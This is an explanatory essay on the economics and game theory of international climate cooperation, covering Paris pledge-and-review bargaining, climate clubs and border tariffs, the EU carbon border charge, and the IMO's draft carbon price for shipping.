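The parties still have to agree on reporting rules, what information a pledge should contain and, above all, money. Developed countries first met their Copenhagen promise of $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late. In Baku in 2024, they agreed to take the lead in raising at least $300 billion a year by 2035, though developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion a year.

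The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund divides its costs among donors by a United Nations scale. The promises of climate finance had no such formula, so each donor could hope that the others would pay. Suppose a payment of 3 to a developing country would bring emission cuts worth 1 to each of ten donors. Together the donors would gain 10, but none would pay 3 alone to gain 1. Climate finance therefore involves a bargain between rich and poor countries over the total, and a prisoners' dilemma among the rich countries over who provides it.

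### Small steps towards deeper cooperation

Some political scientists use "coordination" only for agreements that enforce themselves and call the rest "cooperation". They also classify agreements by how much the parties could gain from acting together.

| | Large possible gains | Small possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not enforce itself** | Deep emission cuts: valuable, but the temptation to cheat grows with depth | Rules for deep-sea mining: governments lost interest once mining looked less profitable |
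| **Enforces itself** | The first ozone limits and the first Paris pledges: likely to succeed, but may leave much of the gain uncollected | The 2014 joint climate announcement by the United States and China: easy, with little at stake at first |

On this view, the first Paris pledges belong in the lower left cell. Stopping climate change would bring very large gains, but governments had promised mainly what they were willing to do anyway. Saudi Arabia's pledge described existing plans. China's pledge emphasized cleaner air and energy security, and its government also hoped to build new export industries. By one estimate at the time, at most about a quarter of world emissions came from places acting mainly to protect the global climate.

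The same political scientists still expected shallow coordination to lead to deeper coordination. Trade negotiators had started with the highest tariffs, which countries could cut to their own advantage. Exporters who benefited then pressed for further tariff cuts, and governments eventually created the World Trade Organization, with binding rules. Climate pledges might similarly produce reliable emissions accounts, some confidence among governments in one another, and industries that profit from cutting emissions further.

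The comparison with trade has a weakness, which its supporters partly acknowledge. A country that raises a tariff harms particular trading partners, who can retaliate against it alone. Extra emissions harm everyone, and other governments cannot withhold a stable climate from the responsible country alone.

The table also leaves out bargaining over terms. An agreement that would be self-enforcing once signed can still fail because the parties prefer different versions of it, as in the battle of the sexes game.

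### When each government offers only its own cut

*A theory of pledge-and-review bargaining* (Harstad, 2022) models the Paris procedure as a game in which all governments announce their own contributions at the same time. Each government then accepts or rejects the whole package. The pledges take effect if all accept; otherwise, the governments start again after a delay.

Harstad's example has two countries. If one cuts emissions by x units more than it would have alone, it bears a cost of x²/2 and the other country gains x. Under joint bargaining with Nash's solution, each would cut 1 extra unit and gain 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

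Now suppose that each country sets only its own pledge, that both expect pledges of 1, and that a round of delay reduces each country's gain by 5 percent. If the first country lowers its pledge to 0.975, the second country's gain falls from 0.5 to 0.475. The second country would lose the same 5 percent by refusing and causing a delay, so it has nothing to gain from refusing. It can also do the same to the first country. Both have this incentive at every pair of pledges that would leave them better off than acting alone, so no such pair is stable, and they can end up doing only what they would have done alone.

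Uncertainty prevents this collapse. A government's willingness to wait depends on elections, other crises and the news, and other governments cannot foresee all of these when they write their pledges. Suppose delay may reduce a country's gain by anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, with every figure equally likely. A slightly lower pledge then carries some risk of rejection.

| Pledge that both expect | Saving from pledging 0.01 less | Chance that the other rejects | Average loss from a delay | Expected loss |
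|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 20% | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 27% | 0.019 | 0.005 |

If a country's pledge is 1, it saves twice as much as it risks by pledging slightly less, so it lowers its pledge. At 0.5, the saving and the risk are equal, so it has no reason to go lower. Each country then gains 0.375, compared with 0.5 under joint bargaining.

In general, a country acts as if it cared about the other's gain, but less than about its own. Harstad's formula for the weight that country i gives to country j is

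w = (ρ<sub>i</sub>/ρ<sub>j</sub>) · f<sub>j</sub>(0) · E(θ<sub>i</sub> | θ<sub>j</sub> = 0)

Here ρ is a country's average cost of delay, and θ is the random factor that raises or lowers that cost in a given round. The term f<sub>j</sub>(0) measures how likely country j is to find delay almost costless. The last term is the average value of i's random factor when delay is almost costless for j. In the example, the three terms are 1, 1/2 and 1, so w is 1/2. If the same events made delay almost costless for both countries, the last term and w would be zero, because a country would lose nothing from rejection just when rejection was most likely.

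The formula gives the highest stable pledge. Lower pledges can also be stable, but Harstad excludes them by assuming that governments occasionally make small mistakes, which gives a country reason to pledge a little more for safety.

The model also assumes that governments ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If they could punish a low pledge by switching to terms worse for the country that made it, even pledges of 1 could be an equilibrium, provided the rounds followed quickly. Reaching high pledges would then be a coordination problem, since all governments would have to expect the same punishment. Harstad doubts that governments could manage this, because countries often replace their negotiators and simple strategies are easier to pass on to successors.

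The game fits the original agreement better than the later rounds. In 2015 a government that disliked the pledges could have refused to adopt the treaty, much as several governments had blocked the Copenhagen Accord. Nobody has to approve the pledges that countries now submit every five years, although a government with a weak pledge may still fear that others will lose interest or leave.

### Why more countries may join

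Low pledges can attract members. Harstad adds the weight w to the standard membership model, in which at most three countries join. With the same costs and benefits as before, each of m members cuts w(m − 1) units more than it would alone, and a country is willing to be a member as long as

m ≤ 1 + 2/w

| Weight on others' gains (w) | Largest stable treaty | Extra cut by each member | Total extra cuts | Gain to each member |
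|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 2 | 42 | 38 |

A country that leaves the 21-member treaty saves the 2 that its extra cuts cost. But each of the other 20 then has one fewer member to take into account and cuts 0.1 less. This lowers the leaver's benefits by 2 in total, so it gains nothing by leaving. If w were 1, each of the others would cut a full unit more for every additional member, and membership would soon cost too much.

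Modest pledges are also easier to keep. Suppose that if any country breaks its pledge, all countries go back to acting alone permanently. Let δ be how much a country values a benefit in the next period relative to the same benefit now. Members keep their pledges if w is no more than 2δ, so δ must be at least 0.5 when w is 1, but only 0.05 when w is 0.1.

A low w is an advantage only while there are more countries to attract. Harstad compares the two treaties by assuming that w was 1 under Kyoto and that 195 countries joined the Paris Agreement because w had fallen to about 1/97. Some countries, such as EU members, might join either kind of treaty. In the model, these committed countries do better under the Paris procedure if they number 28 or fewer, and better under the Kyoto procedure if they number 37, as many as Kyoto had bound.

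However, the committed countries may prefer the Paris procedure even when it produces smaller total cuts. With 28 committed countries, a Kyoto-style treaty would produce 28 × 27 = 756 units of extra cuts, and the Paris procedure only 195 × 2 = 390. The 28 would still prefer the Paris procedure, because each would gain 386 instead of 364.5 while making much smaller cuts itself. Switching to the Paris procedure would increase total cuts only if there were 20 or fewer committed countries. Harstad uses a similar comparison to explain why many developing countries wanted to keep the Kyoto Protocol after richer ones had lost interest in it.

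These figures are only illustrations. The model treats all 195 countries as identical, although a few produce most of the world's emissions. It also makes Kyoto look more ambitious than it was, since its actual limits were mostly modest. Harstad infers w from the number of countries that joined, so wide membership cannot confirm the model. If w were zero, every country could also join, because membership would require nothing of them, but the agreement would achieve nothing. Distinguishing a small w from zero requires examining the pledges themselves.

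### Ten years of pledges

By late 2025, only 60 parties, accounting for 63 percent of world emissions, had submitted pledges for 2035, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that warming would reach 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries fully carried out their pledges, and 2.8°C under existing policies. A year earlier, the estimate for full implementation had been as high as 2.8°C, but PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* attributes 0.1°C of the improvement to changes in method.

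A year later, about two thirds of all countries had submitted new pledges, but the outlook had not improved. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports UNEP's new estimate of 2.6°C of warming if the pledges are fully implemented. The pledges would cut emissions by 11–15 percent between 2025 and 2035, according to the UNEP summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Returning to 1.5°C by 2100, after the lowest overshoot still possible, would require a 45 percent cut. Under the pledges, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes too high for that path and 6 billion tonnes too high to stay below 2°C.

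Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, projects similar warming of 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets and 2.7°C under current policies. It concludes that the 2035 pledges did not meaningfully improve the outlook and that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. A target weaker than what a country's current policies would achieve anyway has no depth, and the assessment ignores any such target.

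The difference in projected warming between pledges and current policies is thus only 0.1–0.2°C. This difference may understate the Paris Agreement's depth, because the agreement could also have influenced current policies. When governments adopted it, projections pointed to 3–3.5°C of warming, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Some of the fall in projected warming since then may be due to the agreement, but cheaper wind and solar power would have lowered emissions without it.

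### The American withdrawal

The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming.

Most countries submitted new pledges after the American exit, just as most other parties to Kyoto carried on after the United States rejected it in 2001. This suggests that their efforts were not conditional on American participation. Climate Action Tracker names Canada and New Zealand, alongside the United States, as countries rolling back their policies, but New Zealand's rollback began under a government elected in 2023, well before the American exit.

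Harstad's membership model does not predict a collapse either. If one of 195 identical members leaves, each of the others lowers its extra cuts by about half a percent, far too little to notice in national pledges. The response to the withdrawal of a country as large as the United States should be bigger, but it is hard to isolate because governments were revising their plans for many other reasons. The record therefore rules out strict retaliation more clearly than weak reciprocity. Other countries also did not promise enough extra cuts to improve the overall outlook.

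### The collapse in Antalya

Turkey and Australia jointly presided over COP31, the climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. Countries were not negotiating national limits, yet the conference became the longest of its kind in history and ended without an overall political agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the United Kingdom and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed "Antalya pact" in the final hours. The draft lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance, and the conference did not reach a decision on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

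Chatterjee and Kung (2026), writing for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, put most of the blame on the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a "transition away from fossil fuels", while many developing countries were ready to accept the pact despite its weakness on finance. In both accounts, the fossil fuel wording was decisive. Under the consensus rule, either side could have saved the pact by giving way, but each preferred no pact to the other's version.

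Countries also had little to lose by refusing the pact, which in Fearon's model leads states to hold out longer. Existing pledges stayed in force, and the conference presidency counted 36 agenda items on which countries agreed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These included arrangements for the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate damage. The pact would mostly have stated political priorities, so a government that thought its wording too weak could reasonably prefer no pact. Euronews' *COP31 failed, but did negotiators prevent an even worse outcome?* (2026) reports that some observers saw hope in the collapse for this reason.

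The parties also failed to agree on guidance for what future pledges should contain, on their programme for faster emission cuts, and on how the climate convention makes decisions. All three items go to the next conference. The missing guidance matters for the small-steps argument because a government can hardly match another's effort without knowing how large it is.

Outside the formal negotiations, some countries went further. About 80 signed up to a goal of getting 35 percent of the world's final energy use from electricity by 2035, and Carbon Brief describes growing coalitions in favour of "roadmaps" for moving away from fossil fuels. Governments that agree on a goal can adopt it without waiting for the rest, but the others are not obliged to follow.

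### Reciprocity or cheaper technology

The best example of reciprocity came in November 2014, before the Paris conference, when the United States and China announced their climate targets together. This probably encouraged other countries to make pledges. But both governments made pledges that served their domestic interests. China, for instance, wanted to reduce the soot that was damaging its people's health.

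Since the Paris Agreement was adopted in 2015, clean energy has often advanced faster than climate diplomacy. UNEP's 2026 summary notes that wind and solar power have consistently grown faster over that period than even the most optimistic forecasts. According to Climate Action Tracker, clean electricity met all the growth in world demand in 2025, and China and India were installing renewables at record pace. If governments had built wind and solar farms mainly to fulfil their pledges, growth should have stayed closer to what they had promised.

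Falling costs can also look like reciprocity. Suppose a unit of cuts is worth 1 to a country and cutting q units costs it kq²/2. Acting alone, the country cuts 1/k units. If cheaper solar panels reduce k from 1 to 0.5, it raises its cut from 1 unit to 2. Other countries can buy the same panels, so their pledges rise at about the same time, even if every government ignores the others' promises.

Evidence of reciprocity would be a country changing its pledge after another country did, in a way that costs and domestic politics could not explain. There is little sign of this in the 2035 round of pledges. Governments had seen one another's earlier pledges, and in 2023 they had reviewed their collective progress and called for a transition away from fossil fuels, but their new targets left projected warming unchanged.

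One country's policies can still change what others do without a bargain. When a government subsidizes solar power, the larger market helps manufacturers lower their prices, and other countries then install more because it benefits them. This resembles the tanker standard, which became cheaper for each port to require as more ships met it. Cheaper technology can bring large emissions cuts under a shallow agreement, but only where each country is better off choosing the clean option on its own.

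## Climate clubs, border charges and sector agreements

Solar panels have become cheap enough for many countries to install them without a treaty. Clean steel and cement still usually cost more than the ordinary kind, so a country that switches alone pays more and may lose customers. Governments could try to change this by taxing imports from countries with weak climate policies, by persuading a few large economies to move first, or by setting common rules for one industry at a time. Each approach aims to create a coordination game, in which a country gains by cutting emissions once enough others do.

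### A tariff on outsiders

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club whose members would each keep their carbon price at or above a common target and put the same small tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of carbon content. He considered duties based on carbon content but thought they would bring in few members. For example, American coal power stations emit a great deal, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so such duties would barely affect them.

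Nordhaus tested the club in a 15-region model of the world economy, in which each region joins only if it gains from doing so. The simulations combined four target carbon prices with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. The table shows some of the results.

| Target price per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub> | Tariff on outsiders | Members, out of 15 regions |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | None | 0 |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 3% | 15 |
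| $50 | 2% | About 3, with changing membership |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with changing membership |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

If every region joined the club, a carbon price of $25 would cut emissions by 18 percent, $50 by 36 percent and $100 by 72 percent. The club works well for modest cuts but badly for the deepest ones.

The model's figures for the United States show why. At a carbon price of $25, joining costs it $8.2 billion a year more than it gains from a better climate. If the other rich countries have joined and the tariff is 4 percent, the United States loses $15.6 billion a year in trade by staying out, but gains $36.7 billion by joining and taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. With the tariff, joining therefore improves its trade position by $52.3 billion a year, far more than the $8.2 billion net cost.

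In these simulations the target price always equals the worldwide damage from a tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>, so a higher price also means more severe climate damage. When both double, a member cuts twice as much and each tonne costs twice as much, so the net cost of joining quadruples. For the United States, it rises to about $33 billion at a target price of $50 and $131 billion at $100. The tariff is still worth only $52.3 billion, so the United States would join at $50 and stay out at $100. At medium tariffs, so few regions joined at a target of $100 that the average carbon price worldwide was lower than with a target of $50. Cheaper technology would help because a club could then reach the same cut with a lower price.

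Much of the American gain also comes from tariffs on outsiders, and this part shrinks as they join. Once every other country has joined, the United States' only remaining incentive to stay is to avoid the tariff itself. Avoiding a 2 percent tariff is worth $10 billion a year, just enough to keep the United States in a club with a carbon price of $25.

Members would still have to agree on the carbon price. If each tonne of emissions does $25 of damage worldwide and the tariff is 5 percent, South Africa would prefer a price of $9, China $14, the United States $28 and the EU $38. Nordhaus leaves this negotiation out of the model. He also rules out side payments, because they would let members renegotiate how the gains are shared. For example, if three regions agree to share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can outvote the third and take 110 each instead of 100. But without payments, countries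 that rely heavily on coal gain little from the club. South Africa joined in only 45 percent of the simulations with a tariff, compared with 88 percent for Canada.

### What retaliation does to a club

Nordhaus assumes that governments would first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg object that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because countries refrain from imposing tariffs only if they expect others to do the same. A country that plans to stay outside the club also has little reason to approve the amendment.

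In their model, N identical countries decide whether to contribute to a public good. A country that doesn't contribute saves f. Free trade with a partner is worth b, and trade is worth only c if the two tax each other's goods. Contributors put tariffs on the rest, who retaliate, while countries on the same side trade freely. The tipping point is

τ = (N − 1)/2 + f/(2(b − c))

A country gains by contributing if more than τ others contribute. The first term of τ is half the number of other countries, because a country wants to belong to the larger trading bloc and would wait for most of the others to join even if contributing cost nothing. The second term is the extra support needed to outweigh what the country saves by not contributing. If τ is N − 1 or more, the game is still a prisoners' dilemma. If τ is lower, the game is a stag hunt in which staying out is always the safer choice.

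Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with German students in groups of five. The students first played five rounds with trade and the public good separate, then voted four times on whether to link the two, playing five rounds after each vote. With f = 3 and c = 0, at least three others had to contribute if free trade with each partner was worth 3, and all four had to if it was worth 1.

Each group used one of two voting rules. In some groups, a single vote was enough to link the issues for everyone, much as one government can impose a tariff without asking the rest. In others, linking required as many votes as the tipping point (three or four out of five), and those who voted for it then had to contribute. Each row of the table covers 20 groups.

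| Value of trade and voting rule | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, one vote enough | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| High, binding majority | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Low, one vote enough | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Low, binding majority | 40% | 75% | 100% |

When one vote was enough to link the issues, groups linked them sooner but failed more often. With low trade gains, fewer than half of these groups coordinated successfully. In 15 of 18 cases, a group that failed either kept failing or gave up on linking. Groups that needed a binding majority took longer to agree but nearly always succeeded once they did. A non-binding majority vote did no better than a single vote, so the advantage came from knowing that supporters would contribute.

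A half-formed club is the worst result. When trade gains are high and two of the five players contribute, the average player gets 11.8 if the issues are linked and 19 if they are separate. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 17 in either case. The players could count on free trade whenever they kept the issues apart, but real governments might not restore free trade so easily after a tariff war.

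### Which countries could tip the rest

A club may not need to persuade every country separately. In *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, Heal and Kunreuther (2011) looked for a "tipping set", a group of countries whose change of policy makes it worthwhile for all the others to follow. Such a set can exist if the game has "increasing differences", meaning that each country's net gain from acting rises as more countries act.

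In one example, ten countries, numbered 1 to 10, decide whether to join a treaty. Each member gets a payoff equal to the number of other members. A country that stays out gets 0.91 times its own number, so country 1 gets 0.91 and country 10 gets 9.1. At first there are no members. If country 10 joins, country 1 can get 1 by joining instead of 0.91, so it joins too. Country 2 can then get 2 instead of 1.82, and the cascade continues until all ten are members.

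Full membership is not quite an equilibrium, although Heal and Kunreuther treat it as one. Country 10 gets 9 as a member but could get 9.1 by leaving, and its departure would undo the whole cascade. The other nine gain about 40 between them, so they could easily pay it to stay. They would then have to settle how much it gets and who pays, which is a bargaining problem.

Heal and Kunreuther argue that increasing differences, where a country gains more from joining as more others join, are plausible for emissions. As membership grows, more countries share the fixed cost of developing new technology, members' industries face fewer competitors from countries without climate policies, and outsiders may face higher costs if members tax imports from them. But the climate benefits do not increase the gain from joining, because Heal and Kunreuther assume that a country gets them whether it joins or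 not. If damage rises faster than emissions, as in Wood's emissions game, cuts by others make a country's own cuts less valuable to it. Lower demand for coal and oil among members can also make these fuels cheaper for everyone else.

Even where increasing differences hold, they may be too weak to produce tipping. Suppose clean production costs a country an extra 10, and each other country that adopts it lowers this cost by 0.5. With 15 other adopters, it still costs 2.5 more than the old method, so a purely selfish country would not switch. If each adopter also imposes a trade penalty worth 0.4 on non-adopters, a country gains by switching once 12 others have. Falling costs and penalties can therefore produce tipping together when neither would alone.

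The EU had acted by 2011 but the rest of the world had not followed, so Heal and Kunreuther concluded that the EU was not a tipping set by itself. They thought the EU and China together might be one. Both had helped make solar power cheaper, and China was where Western governments most feared their heavy industry would move.

### One industry at a time

David Victor, Frank Geels and Simon Sharpe argued in *Accelerating the Low Carbon Transition* (2019) that governments should coordinate separately in sectors such as power, vehicles and steel. A few countries can make up most of the market for a product. If they adopt similar standards or support the same technology, manufacturers can produce more and learn to do it cheaply, which lowers the cost for countries that move later.

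The evidence for falling costs is strongest in the power sector. Heal and Kunreuther reported that the price of solar panels fell from $8 to under $2 per watt of capacity in two years, as subsidies in Germany and Spain created demand and China opened large factories, exporting almost 95 percent of its panels. This supports the claim that larger markets cut costs. It is weaker evidence that governments need a sector agreement to create those markets, because no treaty coordinated the subsidies or the factories. Lower panel prices also do not cover the cost of grids or of closing coal plants early.

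For vehicles, the best precedent is the switch to unleaded petrol. The United States moved first, so it had to find a replacement for lead and work out how to change engines. Japanese and European carmakers had to build suitable engines for the American market anyway, so their own countries only had to adapt their refineries. Italian filling stations sold unleaded petrol to German tourists several years before Italy formally adopted it. Standards in a few large markets could lower the cost of electric cars in the same way. But carmakers can go on building petrol cars for other countries, and those countries would still need charging points for electric ones.

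Steel is a harder case because customers get much the same metal however the mill makes it, and producers in different countries compete for the same orders. If all steelmaking countries adopted a clean standard, none would lose orders to the others, but any one of them could win orders by going back to the cheaper method. Even with a shared standard, the countries therefore face a prisoners' dilemma until clean steel becomes competitive or large markets charge for dirty steel, as the EU has begun to do.

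### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the emissions from producing iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Its full phase began on 1 January 2026; before that, importers only had to report emissions. The charge follows the price of permits in the EU's carbon market. EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price* reports a certificate price of €75.36 per tonne for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second. From February 2027 the price will change weekly, according to S&P Global.

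Suppose a foreign mill releases 2 tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub> for each tonne of steel. At €75 per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub>, the full charge is €150 per tonne of steel. Importers pay less for now, because the EU is phasing in the charge as it withdraws free permits from its own producers. They can also deduct a carbon price paid abroad. If the mill has paid €20 per tonne of CO<sub>2</sub> at home, the full charge falls to €110 per tonne of steel. EU Reporter's *Carbon price paid in Third Countries* (2026) describes the draft rules for this deduction, which the European Commission published in May 2026.

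This deduction gives the exporting country's government a good reason to set its own carbon price. The government collects €40 that would otherwise go to the EU, and the total cost of the steel stays the same. But this reason applies only to goods sold in Europe. If a country sells a tenth of its steel there, pricing the carbon in the other nine-tenths captures no revenue that would have gone to the EU. The country could even send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the dirtier steel elsewhere, without cutting any emissions.

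According to the European Parliament's *CBAM*, a background note on the law, the charge is meant to make imports bear the same carbon price as European goods and to encourage climate action abroad. It is much better suited to the first aim because it covers only a few carbon-heavy products, whereas Nordhaus's tariff would cover everything an outsider sells to the club.

#### The cost of imposing it

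In Nordhaus's model, small tariffs make the members richer as long as nobody retaliates. European governments have worried more about higher prices at home. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a power to remove goods temporarily from its carbon border charge. The European Commission's *Q & A on new Article 27a* (2026) presents this power as a response to severe price effects. Makuch (2026) reports in *Member countries back EU Commission's carbon border tax kill switch* that member governments backed the proposal in June but set a higher threshold for using it. Delépine reports in *Political agreement in principle in EU Council on extending CBAM* that prices would have to rise by more than 50 percent, although Romania and Latvia wanted a threshold of 20 percent.

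EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional deal on 1 December 2026. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that it allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" and adds 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from 2028. The longer list makes it harder to avoid the charge by turning steel into simple parts before export. IEEP's *Is the EU CBAM drifting off the climate policy track* (2026) points out that it also spreads the paperwork to many more firms, including makers of washing machines and car parts. The exemptions weaken the threat a little, because a foreign producer who expects the EU to suspend the charge has less reason to invest in a cleaner plant.

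#### Bargaining with India and others

India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU is imposing its carbon price on them unilaterally, partly because countries that industrialize late have less money to invest in clean plants. *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), from the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, accepts much of this but adds that places with cheap renewable electricity could gain an advantage in the European market. Das reports in *EU's carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* that small Indian steel exporters already face extra costs and weaker European demand.

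Both sides would lose from a trade war, but India wants relief from the charge and the EU wants India to accept it. They bargained over this alongside a wider trade agreement. PTI's *India-EU Trade Deal Set to Address CBAM Hurdles, Says Official* (2026) reports that an Indian official said in July 2026 that the agreement would address the problem. Business Standard's *India gains wider EU steel access under FTA, but carbon levy remains* (2026) reports that the agreement raises India's quotas for selling steel to the EU from about 950,000 tons to 1.64 million but leaves the charge in place. The extra quota works much like a side payment. It did not end the dispute, and in November Euronews' *Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India* (2026) described growing opposition around the world.

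Other countries have also pushed back. Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and that August the EU promised the United States flexibility in applying the charge. As in any bargaining game, each concession gives other governments a reason to hold out for their own. But if the EU refuses all concessions, it runs a greater risk of retaliation.

#### Has the charge spread carbon prices?

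Deutschlandfunk's *CBAM als Wendepunkt* (2026) credits the EU's border charge with moving governments around the world to act, and the timing is consistent with that. In December 2024 Brazil passed a law creating a carbon market, and Turkey did the same in July 2025. China extended its national carbon market from power to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Britain will start its own border charge in 2027, leaving exporters fewer places to sell high-carbon goods without paying. The ozone treaty's trade bans put growing pressure on countries outside it in the same way.

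The EU's border charge explains some of these decisions better than others. Britain already had a carbon price, so its own border charge mainly protects its producers. China's carbon market began trading in 2021, before the EU had adopted its charge. China has since extended the market to steel, cement and aluminium, which the EU's charge also covers, but these industries are among China's largest emitters, so it might have chosen them even without the EU's charge.

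India's conduct is clearer evidence. Its government has asked the EU and Britain to recognize its carbon credit trading scheme, and wants the EU to accept Indian companies as verifiers of emissions, according to IANS's *India must strengthen carbon markets as EU CBAM reshapes trade* (2026). *Govt steps up CBAM support for exporters* (Dey 2026) reports that the government also helps exporters prepare for the charge, including with money for smaller firms. It would be unlikely to do these things without a border charge. Britain has recognized the Indian scheme, although Open Magazine's *UK CBAM Explained* notes that exporters must still prove what they paid.

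So far, the charge has clearly changed how India measures and prices the carbon in its exports. It is much less clear that the charge has lowered India's emissions or led any government to set a carbon price close to Europe's. Better evidence would be emissions falling faster in industries that sell heavily to Europe than in similar industries that do not, without a matching rise in dirtier sales elsewhere.

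## A carbon price for international shipping

The EU can charge for the carbon emitted in making steel when the steel reaches a European port, but ships burn most of their fuel at sea, outside any country's territory. The Paris pledges leave out these emissions, which are about 3 percent of the world total (Gabbatiss 2025, *Q&A*). Governments deal with them through the IMO instead, where they agreed in 2023 that shipping should reach net-zero emissions by or around 2050. In April 2025 they approved a draft law to meet that goal, the Net-Zero Framework.

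Governments drafted the carbon price as an amendment to MARPOL, the treaty that required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Ports could check ships for compliance much as they did for the tanks. But by December 2026, governments had twice postponed adopting the amendment.

### Who would pay

The framework combines a fuel standard with a charge. It would apply to ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume), which produce about 85 percent of international shipping's emissions. Each ship would report how much greenhouse gas its fuel releases per unit of energy, counting emissions from producing the fuel as well as burning it. The IMO puts the current average at 93.3 grams per megajoule. Ships would face two limits, set 4 and 17 percent below that average in 2028 and 30 and 43 percent below it by 2035.

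An owner would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the looser limit and $100 for each tonne between the two limits. Instead of paying the $380, the owner could buy credits from ships that had emitted less than the stricter limit allowed. In 2028, the owner of a ship that burns average fuel and emits 100,000 tonnes a year would owe $380 a tonne on 4,000 tonnes and $100 a tonne on 13,000 tonnes. The total would be $2.82 million, or about $28 per tonne emitted.

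Governments and shipowners began with very different proposals. Pacific island states wanted a levy of at least $150 on every tonne, the EU proposed $100, and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, proposed $20. China proposed tradable credits with no levy, with support from Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The table shows what the same ship would have paid under several of these proposals.

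| Proposal | Yearly charge on the ship |
|---|---|
| Pacific islands' levy | $15 million or more |
| EU's levy | $10 million |
| Framework as approved, in 2028 | $2.8 million |
| Shipowners' levy | $2 million |
| Limits for 2028 proposed by groups led by Saudi Arabia and Argentina, at the approved prices | $0.9 million |

The approved charge would start close to what the shipowners had suggested and then grow. If the ship still burned the same fuel in 2035, its charge that year would be $12.7 million at the same prices.

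More than 60 countries had supported a levy, and one analysis Gabbatiss cites found that they probably had enough votes to pass it. They gave up the levy to seek a broader agreement, and the talks moved to a proposal from Singapore for tradable credits with two price levels, but Saudi Arabia still voted against the result.

### Who would receive the money

Researchers at University College London (UCL) estimated that the charges would raise $11–12 billion a year in the first three years. The money would go into a new fund, which would reward ships that use very clean fuels, pay for research and training, and help developing countries, especially small islands and the poorest states. The researchers thought the fund would fall short, since the rewards alone might cost $12–24 billion a year in the early 2030s. Owners of clean ships and vulnerable countries would therefore compete for the same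 money.

The tanker rules created no such fund. Ballast tanks were expensive, but the owner paid a shipyard for them, so governments never had to agree on who should receive the money. They do under the framework, and the BBC's *Global breakthrough to tackle shipping emissions* attributes the American objection to this "redistribution".

Governments disagreed about who would lose from a levy. Sixteen countries argued before the April meeting that a levy would hurt developing countries' exports and raise food prices. A UN study had found that world output would fall least with a levy of $150–300 if the proceeds went to the poorest countries and small islands. Brazil dismissed some of the study's results as nonsensical.

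### From a vote to a binding rule

Only the 108 parties to the relevant annex of MARPOL, which together have 97 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, can vote on adoption. To be adopted, an amendment must win the support of two thirds of those that vote yes or no. It takes effect 16 months after adoption unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's tonnage, object within the first ten months. It then binds every party except those that formally objected.

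This is much easier than bringing the original MARPOL convention into force, which required enough governments to ratify it. Objecting would also do little for a country's shipowners. Under MARPOL, ports must treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than others, so an objector's ships would still face the charge wherever ports enforced it.

Enforcement would be a little harder than it was for tankers, however, because inspectors can see a ballast tank but cannot tell from a sample of methanol how much greenhouse gas its production released. Ports would have to rely on certificates and on an IMO register showing whether each ship had paid what it owed, and the IMO has not finished its rules for certifying fuels.

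### Approval and postponement

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: approve the framework | 63 | 16 | 25 |
| October 2025: postpone adoption for a year | 57 | 49 | 21 |

Saudi Arabia called both votes. In April the EU, China, India and Brazil voted for the framework, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates voted against it. Pacific island states abstained because they thought it too weak. The United States had walked out earlier in the week.

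The April majority was 80 percent, well above the two thirds that adoption would need. But opponents of the framework could have blocked adoption by persuading only 11 of the 63 supporters to vote no, which would have lowered the share to 66 percent, just below the threshold.

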